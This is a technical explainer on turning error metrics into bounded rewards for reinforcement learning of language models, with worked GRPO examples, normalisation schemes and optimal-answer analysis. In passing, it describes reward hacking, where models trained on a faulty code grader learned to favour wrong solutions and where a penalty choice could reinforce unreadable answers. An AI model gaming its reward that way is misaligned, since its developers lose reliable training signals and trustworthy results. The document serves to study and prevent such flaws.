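# Turning Error Metrics into Bounded Rewards for Training Language Models

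## Error scores, rewards and how a language model learns from them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do many tasks whose answer is a number. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained models to predict how long a piece of code takes to run, how much memory it needs and how well a molecule dissolves in water. Other models act as judges and grade written answers on a numeric scale. Such predictions are usually scored with an error metric, which measures how far they are from the truth, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a score determines which of them become more likely. Unlike an error, this score, called a reward, must be higher for better answers.

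A common way to turn an error into a reward is to divide the error by the largest possible error and subtract the result from 1. The reward then ranges from 0 for the worst possible answer to 1 for an exactly correct one. The conversion takes one line of code, but its consequences depend on the error metric and on the algorithm that uses the reward.

### Absolute error and squared error

Take a model that reads a product review and predicts the rating its author gave, a whole number from 1 to 5. Write $y$ for the true rating and $p$ for the prediction. The absolute error is the distance between them, $|p - y|$. If the true rating is 5, an answer of 4 has an error of 1 and an answer of 1 has an error of 4. Mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average of these distances over $n$ predictions:

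$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - y_i|$$

Suppose the true ratings of four reviews are 5, 3, 2 and 4, and the model predicts 4, 3, 4 and 1. The absolute errors are 1, 0, 2 and 3, so the MAE is 6/4 = 1.5. MAE has the same unit as the quantity being predicted, so the model is off by 1.5 rating points on average.

Squared error, $(p - y)^2$, puts more weight on large misses. The same four predictions have squared errors of 1, 0, 4 and 9, with a mean of 3.5. The three-point miss makes up half of the total absolute error but nearly two thirds of the total squared error. To return to the original unit, researchers take the square root of the mean, which here is about 1.87 points.

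### Policies, rollouts and updates

In reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy, a function that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the action is a whole written answer. Given the same review many times, the model might answer 4 on half of the occasions, 5 on a third of them and something lower on the rest. Each complete answer sampled during training is a rollout. (The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the prompt as part of the rollout too.)

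Each rollout then receives a reward. In some set-ups, a second neural network trained on human preferences supplies it. For numeric predictions, a short program is enough because the true value $y$ is already recorded. The program extracts the predicted number from the text, compares it with $y$ and returns a score. A rule that takes the last number in the text would misread "a 4 out of 5" as 5. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends a fixed slot for the final answer and no guessing when the slot is empty.

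The reward changes the model through a policy-gradient update, which Lambert reduces to a product of two things:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to answer $a$ after prompt $s$. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes this answer more likely. $\Psi$ is the score, a single number. A positive score makes the answer more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score further from zero changes the parameters more.

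The training update uses the reward program's output only as a multiplier, so it doesn't require differentiating through the program, including the step that extracts a "4" from a paragraph of text. Any error that a program can compute can therefore be used for training once it is converted into a suitable reward.

### The group as a baseline

Verma points out that a reward of 0.7 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage, as $\Psi$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline.

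Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples several rollouts for the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. These rollouts form the group. Its size varies a good deal: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, Park and colleagues 12. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

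$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where mean(r) is the average of the group's rewards and std(r) is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around that average.

Suppose a review has a true rating of 5 and a group of four rollouts answers 5, 4, 4 and 1. The errors are 0, 1, 1 and 4. Negating them so that higher is better gives rewards of 0, −1, −1 and −4, with a mean of −1.5. The squared distances from that mean are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 6.25. Their average is 2.25, so the standard deviation is its square root, 1.5.

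| Answer | Error | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 | −1.67 |

The update pushes the model towards the rollout that answered 5, less strongly towards the two that answered 4, and away from the one that answered 1. The 4s are wrong, but the update still reinforces them because their rewards are above the group average. If the average were higher than their rewards, the update would push the model away from the 4s.

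This calculation divides the sum of squares by four, the number of rollouts. Some software divides by one less, here three, which gives a standard deviation of 1.73 and shrinks every advantage by about 13 per cent. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, along with group size and reward diversity, among the factors that affect the quality of the estimate. *EgoLAP* (2026), which trains a model to write out movements for robot arms, uses the convention in the table.

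When all rewards in a group are equal, the numerator of the advantage and the standard deviation that divides it are both zero. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, while *EgoLAP* sets the advantages to zero if the rewards differ by no more than a millionth. Either way, the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A variant of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much the scale of the reward affects the update.

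In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model reasons for a paragraph before it gives a rating, training raises or lowers the probability of every token in that paragraph according to the reward for the final rating. GRPO also borrows a clipping rule from PPO, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed too much since the model wrote the rollout, typically by about 20 per cent.

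The standard form of GRPO includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy from before training. A larger coefficient on this penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, so the reward can change it less. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient to 0.04, but according to Lambert, many recent projects that train models to reason have switched the penalty off.

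### Why an error cannot serve as it stands

The most obvious problem with using an error as a reward is its sign. If the raw errors 0, 1, 1 and 4 are put into the GRPO formula, every advantage in the table changes sign. The answer 1 receives +1.67 and the correct answer receives −1, so training would steer the model towards the worst rating on the scale. Putting a minus sign in front of the error fixes this, and many projects make no further change. Park and colleagues describe the negative squared error, $-(p-y)^2$, as a standard reward for numeric prediction and use it as the baseline for their own method.

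Using a negated error as the reward keeps the error's units. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the model trained on that reward had an MAE of 0.012 milliseconds on the running time of code and 29.8 thousand bytes on its memory use, so the two figures can't be meaningfully compared. Rank correlation, which measures whether predictions come in the right order whatever the unit, was much higher for memory (0.92) than for running time (0.60). A reward that adds errors in different units needs an explicit conversion rate between them. *EgoLAP* counts a position error of 2 centimetres along one axis, an orientation error of 10 degrees and a wrong gripper state as one unit of penalty each. Its designers had to choose that rate because the errors themselves don't determine it.

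Errors in predicting memory use also have no upper limit, whereas a permitted answer on a scale from 1 to 5 can miss by at most 4. Park and colleagues also tested the model before any such training, with only examples in its prompt, and found an MAE on memory of 3.46 × 10⁸ thousand bytes, or about 346 gigabytes, compared with 29.5 thousand bytes after ordinary training on correct answers. A few absurd answers may well account for the larger average.

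Unbounded errors also make it harder to score rollouts that contain no readable number. The program has to give these rollouts some reward, but an unbounded error has no natural worst value to assign. For their squared-error baseline, Park and colleagues used the lowest reward in the current batch instead. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, 0 is the obvious choice. Lambert lists scaling rewards to that range among the implementation choices that can make learning more stable.

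### What exact-match scoring throws away

A simpler reward is 1 if the answer equals the true value and 0 otherwise. It has the right sign, no units and firm bounds. It suits arithmetic problems, where a near miss is usually just wrong, but for ratings it ignores how far a wrong answer is from the true value. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a true score of 5, for which predictions of 4 and 1 both earn 0, although 4 is much better.

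In the same four rollouts, exact-match rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others an advantage of −0.58. The update therefore discourages the answers of 4 as strongly as the answer of 1.

Exact match works less well when a group has no correct answer. If the rollouts answer 4, 4, 2 and 1, all four exact-match rewards and advantages are 0. Negative absolute errors would still give the two 4s an advantage of 0.96 each and the 1 an advantage of −1.35. Verma reports an extreme case in which an all-or-nothing reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps on a task far beyond the model's ability. A graded reward would help there only if some wrong answers were closer to correct than others. In Verma's experience, graded rewards also give a model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

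Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answer word by word, has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that its loss treats all incorrect number tokens equally, regardless of their distance from the target. This is one reason for using reinforcement learning on numeric tasks.

### Measuring a model and training it

Researchers can compute an error metric on a finished model's answers to support a claim about its performance, or they can build the metric into a reward used to train the model. A reward can track real performance closely at first, then diverge from it as training changes the model's answers.

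The difference is clearest when the score has a flaw. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained a model on mathematics and programming with five different rewards, then graded saved answers with several scorers. The choice of scorer hardly mattered on mathematics, where all five scorers found gains of 28 to 33 percentage points and differed by at most 1.1 points for any one trained model. On programming, an audit found that the program meant to test the model's code had never run some of the tests, so wrong code could pass.

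The faulty grading program had inflated the reported accuracy. In principle, a repaired program can correct those scores by grading the saved answers again. But three of the models had also received their training rewards from the faulty program, so they had learned from a signal that rewarded non-solutions, and regrading could not undo that. Fetanat dropped them from the study and left their retraining for later.

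A metric that has worked well in published evaluations may therefore still make a poor reward. An evaluation scores answers the model would have given anyway, but training updates the model thousands of times to favour whatever raises the metric, including answers that score well for reasons its designers did not intend. When the reward rises but the performance it is meant to measure does not, this is called reward hacking.

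Evidence on rescaled error rewards comes from mathematical derivations, controlled experiments and reported cases. A derivation can show which answer earns the highest expected reward, but not whether training will lead a model to give that answer. An experiment that changes only the reward shows how the change affected particular models on particular data, often over only a few runs. A reported case of a model exploiting its score proves that this failure can happen, but doesn't show how often it does.

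## How the rescaling works

On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer can miss a true rating of 5 by four points, but it can miss a true rating of 3 by only two. The largest possible error on an item, or worst attainable error, depends on its true value. The farthest permitted answer always lies at one end of the scale. For a scale from $L$ to $U$ and a true value $y$, the worst attainable error is therefore the longer of the two distances from $y$ to the ends:

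$$w(y) = \max(y - L,\; U - y)$$

With this denominator, the reward for an answer $p$ between $L$ and $U$ is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|p - y|}{w(y)}$$

If the true rating is 4, the largest possible error is 3, which comes from answering 1. An answer of 4 then earns a reward of 1, answers of 3 and 5 earn 2/3, an answer of 2 earns 1/3, and an answer of 1 earns 0.

*A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise and Henrion, 2013), written in the mid-1980s, used this denominator to grade the probabilities produced by expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules. An estimate of a probability $q$ can be wrong by at most $\max(q, 1-q)$, which is $w$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Raw errors are hard to compare across cases because an error close to 0.5 is nearly the worst possible when the true probability is 0.5, but about average when the true probability is close to 0 or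 1.

### One denominator for the whole scale, or one per item

Per-item normalisation divides each error by $w(y)$. Range normalisation is simpler and divides every error by the full width of the scale, $U - L$. If the true rating is 4, an answer of 2 gets a reward of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 with per-item normalisation and 1 − 2/4 = 1/2 with range normalisation. The two methods agree only when the true value lies at an end of the scale.

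| True rating | Worst attainable error | One-point miss, per item | One-point miss, by range | Worst answer, by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When the error is divided by the range of the scale, a one-point miss lowers the reward by the same amount everywhere, but even the worst answer to a review with a true rating of 3 earns 0.5. Per-item normalisation, which divides by the largest error possible for each item, uses the full span from 0 to 1 on every item, but a one-point miss lowers the reward twice as much when the true rating is in the middle of the scale as when it is at either end.

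*Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2018) describes this conflict for programs that estimate what share of a collection falls into each category. If the range of possible scores differs between test samples, the samples with a wider range have more influence on the average. Per-item normalisation corrects this by giving each sample its own denominator, but equal errors then no longer get equal scores. In one example, an airline estimates how many passengers won't turn up so that it can sell their seats twice. An estimate of 5 per cent when the truth is 10 leaves as many seats empty as an estimate of 15 per cent when the truth is 20, but per-item normalisation scores the first at 0.944 and the second at 0.938.

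In other tasks, the same error should count for more when the true share is small. If a disease causes 0.01 per cent of deaths, an estimate of 1.01 per cent might suggest an epidemic, while an estimate of 11 per cent for a disease that causes 10 per cent would hardly matter. Per-item normalisation penalises the second error slightly more, because it divides by 0.9999 for the rare disease and by 0.9 for the common one.

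Sebastiani argues that suiting the application matters more than having a common range, because unequal ranges affect every system in a comparison in the same way. That argument applies to grading finished systems. In training, the denominator can also change which answer has the highest average reward when the model is unsure of the true value.

Range normalisation is still in use, especially where one model has to learn several scales. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained a model with GRPO to grade school essays on scales that ran from 0–3 to 0–60. Their reward is the negated error divided by one tenth of the scale's width, so it runs from −10 to 0. Leaving out the "1 minus" doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant. The factor of ten matters because they add a second reward, between 0 and 1, for the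 quality of the written feedback. A one-point error lowers the reward by 3.33 on the 0–3 scale, more than perfect feedback can add, but by only 0.17 on the 0–60 scale.

The denominator has to be an error that an answer could really make. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) divides each motor quantity by its limit and subtracts a weighted sum of absolute errors from 1. The paper describes the resulting rewards as ranging from 0 to 1. But a current that can flow in both directions runs from −1 to +1 after this scaling, so its error can reach 2 and the reward can fall to −1. Dividing the error by the distance between the two limits would restore the intended range.

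### Several predictions in one response

A model may have to give two ratings in one response, say one for a restaurant's food and one for its service. Suppose the true ratings are 1 and 3 and the model misses each by two points. The worst attainable errors are 4 for the food and 2 for the service. Dividing the summed errors by the summed worst errors gives

$$1 - \frac{2 + 2}{4 + 2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

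whereas averaging the two ratios gives

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4}$$

Dividing the sums lowers the reward by 1/6 for each point of error, whichever rating it falls on. Averaging the ratios lowers it by 1/8 per point on the food and 1/4 per point on the service, so a one-point improvement on the service raises the reward twice as much as one on the food. Dividing the sums makes sense when a point means the same on every item. When predictions are in different units, such as minutes and dollars, the ratios should be averaged instead, because they have no units.

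The program must also handle predictions missing from the response. If the program scored only the ratings it found, the model could omit the service rating and get a reward of 1 − 2/4 = 1/2 for the food rating alone. Assigning a missing prediction its largest possible error removes that gain.

### Predicted shares

Shares of a whole need a different denominator because they must add up to 1. Suppose the shares of customers who rated a product good, fair and poor were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Taken separately, the predictions for these shares could be wrong by at most 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2.0. No prediction can make all three errors at once, because overestimating one share means underestimating others.

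As Sebastiani shows, the worst prediction puts everything into the category with the smallest true share. Write $m$ for that share. The prediction overestimates this category by $1 - m$ and underestimates the remaining categories by $1 - m$ in total, so the absolute errors sum to $2(1 - m)$. Over $k$ categories, the largest possible MAE is

$$\frac{2(1 - m)}{k}$$

No prediction does worse. The predicted and true shares each add up to 1, so at least one category must receive at least its true share. The two sets of shares therefore overlap by at least $m$, and the summed absolute error is twice the part that does not overlap.

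In the example, the summed error is 0.2 and the worst possible sum is 1.6, so the reward is 1 − 0.2/1.6 = 0.875. The number of categories cancels out of the ratio. Dividing by 2.0 instead would give 0.9, but then the worst possible prediction would still receive 0.2. With two categories, the formula reduces to the one for a single probability, which Sebastiani traces to Barranquero and colleagues, who used it as an accuracy score in 2015.

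Raw MAE is a poor measure here because its upper bound shrinks as the number of categories grows. With ten equally common categories, the largest possible MAE is only 0.18, so an MAE of 0.15 would be close to the worst possible result. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) sums the errors instead of averaging them, which gives an upper bound of 2 for any number of categories. For shares, dividing that sum by 2 is the equivalent of range normalisation.

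All of this assumes that one response states all the shares. If each rollout simulates one person's answer, the shares exist only across many rollouts, so a single rollout has no share error. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) presents a method for this case that converts the differences between simulated and human frequencies into a reward for each rollout.

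### What an uninformed answer earns

A reward of 0 marks the worst possible answer, which is much worse than chance. Suppose true ratings are spread evenly over 1 to 5 and a model answers 3 to every review without reading it. With per-item scaling, its rewards for true ratings of 1 to 5 are 1/2, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, an average of 0.67. Scaling by the range instead gives the same answers an average of 0.70. A model that picks ratings at random averages 0.49 with per-item scaling and 0.60 with range scaling.

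Uneven data can raise the figure further. If 70 per cent of the true ratings are 5, 20 per cent are 4 and 10 per cent are 1, always answering 5 earns 0.83 per item. An average reward of 0.8 could come from a model that has learned a good deal about reviews or from one that has learned only which rating is most common. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found a related problem in evaluations of models that imitate survey respondents. The models seemed to approximate people's numerical responses well when judged by average answers, but they matched the distribution of responses less well than one of the study's baselines. Publishing the score of an uninformed answer next to the model's makes such results much easier to notice.

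The rescaling can also assign 0 directly to an uninformed answer. Wise and Henrion gave 1 to an exact estimate, 0 to an error equal to the average error of random guessing, and −1 to the worst possible error, with scores changing linearly in between. For a true rating of 4 on the 1 to 5 scale, random guessing has an average error of 1.4. An answer of 2, which is off by 2, would then earn about −0.38 instead of 1/3.

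A more general version divides by the error $b$ of a reference predictor, which may be a fixed answer, a simple statistical rule or an older model:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|p - y|}{b}$$

An answer with the same error as the reference earns 0, a better one earns more and a worse one earns less. Always answering 3 has an MAE of 1.2 on evenly spread ratings. With this as the reference error ($b = 1.2$), an exact answer earns 1, a one-point miss earns 0.17 and a four-point miss earns −2.33. Zero is more informative on this scale, but the reward no longer stays between 0 and 1. Raising negative rewards to 0 would restore the bounds, but a model that starts out worse than the reference would then earn 0 for most of its answers and have little to learn from.

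If $b$ is the reference's error on each separate item, the division fails whenever the reference is exactly right, because $b$ is 0. When the reference is almost right, an ordinary miss produces an enormous penalty. Chen, Gao and Wu (2024), in *Dynamic feature selection in medical predictive monitoring by reinforcement learning*, set a minimum for the denominator. They were training a program to decide which medical measurements to update, and had found that raw MAE gave unstable advantages because a few patients' results were very hard to predict. Their formula subtracts the reference error from the new error and divides the result by the reference error or the minimum, whichever is larger. As printed, its value rises with the error, so a reward needs the opposite sign. With a reference error of 0.1 and a new error of 2, the penalty would be 19 without a minimum and 3.8 with a minimum of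 0.5. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on the chosen minimum, and a badly estimated denominator can distort training.

### Targets with no upper limit

A delay in minutes has no upper bound $U$, so $w(y)$ is undefined. Using the largest value in the data instead works badly when a few values are extreme. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, collected data on 21,092 public transport disruptions in New York. The disruptions lasted from 0 to 3,752 minutes, with a mean of 42.6 and a median of 13. If $U$ were set to 3,752, the worst attainable error for a 13-minute disruption would be 3,739 minutes, and an answer that was wrong by an hour would receive a reward of 0.984.

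Fang and colleagues chose a tolerance reward, which gives credit only when the error is below a threshold $\delta$:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{|p - y|}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

With a threshold of 30 minutes and $\alpha = 1$, a 10-minute error receives a reward of 0.67. With $\alpha = 2$ it receives 0.89, and as $\alpha$ grows the reward approaches an all-or-nothing score that gives 1 for any error under 30 minutes. Errors of 31 minutes and 31 hours both receive 0, so the reward cannot guide a model to reduce a very large error unless the improved answer falls within the threshold.

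Exponential decay has no such cut-off. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Perception-Time Scaling to Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained models to estimate lengths, perimeters and areas in images of simple shapes, with the reward

$$r = e^{-\alpha |p - y| / y}$$

The reward falls steeply for small errors and flattens out for large ones. The steepness depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$, an estimate that is 10 per cent off earns 0.74 and one that is 50 per cent off earns 0.22. In tests, 64.7 per cent of estimates came within 10 per cent of the truth with $\alpha = 3$, compared with 53.0 per cent with $\alpha = 1$ and 36.0 per cent with $\alpha = 5$. A decay that is too gentle hardly separates good answers from excellent ones, and one that is too steep gives almost no reward to answers that aren't already close.

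*RadReason* (2025), which trains a model to grade radiology reports, converts the squared error into a reward with a Gaussian curve. The curve is flat at the top, so very small errors barely lower the reward. This suits cases where the true values are noisy measurements, because the model gains almost nothing by matching their last decimal.

Li and colleagues' formula also divides by the true value, which makes the error relative. The simplest reward based on relative error is $1 - |p - y|/y$. It has no units, but it is undefined when the true value is 0, as some of the durations in the transit data are. The reward also has no lower limit for overestimates, whereas underestimates never earn less than 0 if predictions can't be negative. The same relative error can also correspond to very different absolute errors. An error of 10 per cent is 0.002 on a distance of 0.02 and 5 on a distance of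 50. Li and colleagues thought this might confuse a model early in training, so they started with targets below 1 and added the rest later.

When $p$ and $y$ are positive, dividing the smaller by the larger gives a relative reward between 0 and 1. Sebastiani discusses this ratio as a score for shares. The table compares the four rewards for a true delay of 20 minutes.

| Answer (minutes) | Tolerance, δ = 30, α = 1 | Exponential, α = 3 | 1 − relative error | Smaller ÷ larger |
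|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.0001 | −2 | 0.25 |

All four rank these answers in the same order, apart from ties, but the gaps between successive answers differ widely from one to another.

### Out-of-range and unreadable answers

A language model can answer with a number outside the scale. If it answers 9 to a review with a true rating of 4, the error is 5 and the formula gives 1 − 5/3, or −0.67. Changing the 9 to 5, the nearest permitted value, would make the reward too high. The answer would earn 0.67, or a full 1 if the true rating were 5. Giving every out-of-range answer a reward of 0 keeps the reward within its bounds and leaves the model nothing to gain from such answers. Traue and colleagues follow a similar rule in their motor simulations, which stop and return the lowest possible reward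 when a quantity exceeds its safety limit.

A badly chosen penalty can reward unreadable answers more than honest guesses. Fang and colleagues also tested the negated absolute error as a reward, and assigned unreadable answers an error equal to the threshold, here 30 minutes, so each received a reward of −30. Suppose the model can't tell whether a disruption will be short or long, and its best honest guess has an expected error of 40 minutes. The guess receives −40 on average, so an answer with no number scores 10 points higher. An error of 40 minutes is realistic, since the language models that Fang and colleagues trained missed by 38 to 40 minutes on average. A model would have to produce some unreadable answers during training to learn this, but the reward would then reinforce them.

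Under the tolerance reward, Fang and colleagues gave unreadable answers 0, so writing nonsense can never earn more than guessing. Suppose the guess with an expected error of 40 minutes misses by 10 minutes half the time and by 70 the other half. With a threshold of 30 minutes and $\alpha = 1$, it earns 0.67 or 0, an average of 0.33. If every plausible guess missed by more than 30 minutes, guessing and writing nonsense would both earn 0.

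Giving unreadable answers a reward of 0 works because no readable answer can score lower. If the reward were the negated error, 0 would be the highest possible reward, so an unreadable answer would score as well as a perfect one. Under reference-predictor scaling, the reference earns 0, so an unreadable answer would beat any guess expected to do worse than the reference. Giving unreadable answers the lowest reward in the batch, as Park and colleagues did for their squared-error baseline, also keeps them from outscoring any readable answer in that batch.

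The pseudocode below handles one or more predictions on a common scale with $L < U$. The parser returns one entry per expected prediction and leaves an entry empty if it finds no clear number. Missing, unreadable and out-of-range predictions receive the worst attainable error, so a response with no usable predictions earns 0.

```
function reward(response, truths, L, U):
    answers = parse(response, expected = length(truths))
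    total_error = 0
    total_worst = 0
    for each p, y in pairs(answers, truths):
        worst = max(y - L, U - y)
        if p is a finite number and L <= p <= U:
            total_error = total_error + abs(p - y)
        else:
            total_error = total_error + worst
        total_worst = total_worst + worst
    return 1 - total_error / total_worst
```

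## Which answer the rescaled reward asks for

A model that knows a review's true rating earns the most by stating it, whatever the denominator. The denominator matters when the model is unsure. Suppose that 55 per cent of the reviews that read like a given one have a true rating of 5 and the other 45 per cent have a true rating of 1. The best answer is the one with the highest expected reward, which is the average of what it would earn for each possible true rating, weighted by the probability of that rating.

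*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much the best answer depends on the error metric. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew the process behind the prices forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The statistician did worse on MAE because the mean is the wrong forecast for absolute error. A forecaster who reported the median of the same distribution, a little under half the mean, had an MAE of 0.86.

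### Medians and means

Write $Y$ for the unknown true value and $p$ for the answer. If the answer rises by a small step $h$, the absolute error grows by $h$ whenever the true value is at or below $p$, and shrinks by $h$ whenever it is above. The expected error therefore changes by

$$h\,[\Pr(Y \le p) - \Pr(Y > p)]$$

Raising the answer $p$ lowers the expected error while less than half of the probability lies at or below $p$, and increases it once more than half does. The expected error is therefore smallest at the median, the point that splits the probability in half.

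For squared error, write $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$. Expanding the square around $\mu$ gives

$$E[(p - Y)^2] = (p - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$$

because the cross term averages to zero. The variance of $Y$ doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer is the mean.

For the mixed review, the median rating is 5 and the mean is 3.2. Answering 5 gives an expected absolute error of 1.8, compared with 2.0 for answering 3. The order reverses with squared error, where answering 5 gives an expected error of 7.2 and answering 3 gives 4.0. A model trained on squared error therefore does best by answering 3, even though none of these reviews has that rating.

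Range normalisation leaves the median as the best answer, because $1 - E|p - Y|/(U - L)$ is highest where the expected absolute error is lowest. More generally, Gneiting notes that multiplying an error by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the true value, doesn't change the best answer. Dividing by an amount that depends on the true value can change it.

### Per-item normalisation and the weighted median

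With the worst attainable error $w(y)$ as the denominator, the expected reward is

$$1 - \sum_y \frac{\Pr(y)}{w(y)}\,|p - y|$$

This is an expected absolute error with each possible true value $y$ weighted in proportion to $\Pr(y)/w(y)$ instead of $\Pr(y)$. The argument for the median still holds with these weights, so the best answer is a weighted median. Gneiting proves more generally that when a score is weighted by a function of the true value, the best answer is the same kind of quantity as before, computed from a reweighted distribution.

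On a scale from 0 to 10, a model might give probability 0.6 to a true value of 0 and 0.4 to a true value of 5.

| True value | Probability | Worst attainable error | Probability ÷ worst error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.06 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.08 | 57% |

With range normalisation, an answer of 0 earns 1 if it is right and 0.5 if the truth is 5, so it averages 0.8. An answer of 5 averages 0.7. With per-item normalisation, an answer of 5 still averages 0.7, but an answer of 0 averages only 0.6, because it is the worst possible answer when the truth is 5 and so earns nothing in that case. The model therefore does better by answering 5, even though 5 is the less likely value.

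The distortion is limited because the worst attainable error is always between half the width of the scale and the full width, so one true value can count at most twice as much as another. At least a third of the original probability therefore lies at or below the weighted median, and at least a third at or above it. When the choice is between an end of the scale and its middle, the two normalisations give different answers only if the end's probability is between one half and two thirds.

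The weights are largest in the middle of the scale, so per-item normalisation usually pulls the best answer toward the middle, but not always. Suppose the true value is 3 with probability 0.45, 4 with probability 0.10 and 10 with probability 0.45. The median is 4, but per-item normalisation discounts the 10 most heavily, which moves the best answer away from the middle, to 3. The expected reward is 0.668 for answering 3 and 0.666 for answering 4.

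If a project will report plain MAE, per-item normalisation trains the model towards a different answer from the one that would score best in the evaluation. There is no conflict if the evaluation also uses per-item normalised scores. GRPO can cancel the per-item weights during training, because all rollouts in a group share one true value and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes any common factor.

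When the reward divides summed errors by summed worst errors, putting several predictions in one response weakens the effect, because the denominator depends only partly on any one true value. With $n$ predictions on the same scale whose true values are unrelated, one value of a given item can count at most $(n + 1)/n$ times as much as another, which is twice as much for a single prediction and 1.1 times as much for ten. If the true values tend to move together, so do the worst errors, and the effect can stay at full strength. For predicted shares, the denominator is smallest when the true shares are equal, so even splits count for more, by at most a factor of two with two categories and 11 per cent with ten.

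Other denominators can distort the best answer more. The relative-error reward $1 - |p - y|/y$ weights each possible true value by $1/y$, which grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero. Suppose a delay will last 10 minutes with probability 0.4 and 60 minutes with probability 0.6. The median is 60, but answering 60 earns an expected reward of −1.0, while answering 10 earns 0.5. Gneiting warns that this metric favors severe underforecasts. In the asset simulation, forecasts scored better the closer they were to zero. Relative error was nonetheless the most common of the measures compared in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting's paper cites.

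Dividing by a reference predictor's error on each item also shifts the answer. It gives the most weight to true values close to the reference's prediction, so the reward draws the model towards copying the reference. Weather forecasters' skill scores divide a forecaster's average improvement over a reference by the largest improvement possible. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that honest forecasts are generally not optimal under such scores, even when they are optimal under the original score. For one common skill score, the gain from departing from an honest forecast becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. This depends on averaging over many forecasts, which a reward computed on one item at a time does not do.

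### The target of a tolerance reward

An all-or-nothing tolerance reward gives 1 if the error is at most $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that the truth lies within $\delta$ of the answer, so the best answer is the centre of the most likely interval of width $2\delta$. Far-off possible values don't affect this answer, however extreme they are. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) proves that this is essentially the only kind of score that singles out that centre.

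The table shows the best answers on a 0 to 10 scale when the true value is 0 with probability 0.35, 6 with probability 0.20, 7 with probability 0.25 and 8 with probability 0.20.

| Reward based on | Target | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Most likely value | 0 |
| Error of at most 1 | Centre of the likeliest interval | 7 |
| Absolute error, by range | Median | 6 |
| Absolute error, per item | Weighted median | 6 |
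| Squared error | Mean | 4.55 |

For the same beliefs, the best answer ranges from 0 to 7 depending on the reward. Tightening the tolerance from one point to an exact match moves the best answer across most of the scale.

For continuous quantities, the tolerance can't shrink to zero, because the reward would then almost never be positive. Very narrow tolerances also require a lot of data. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) reports a simulation in which the centre of the interval that scored best on a sample was a poor estimate of the true centre.

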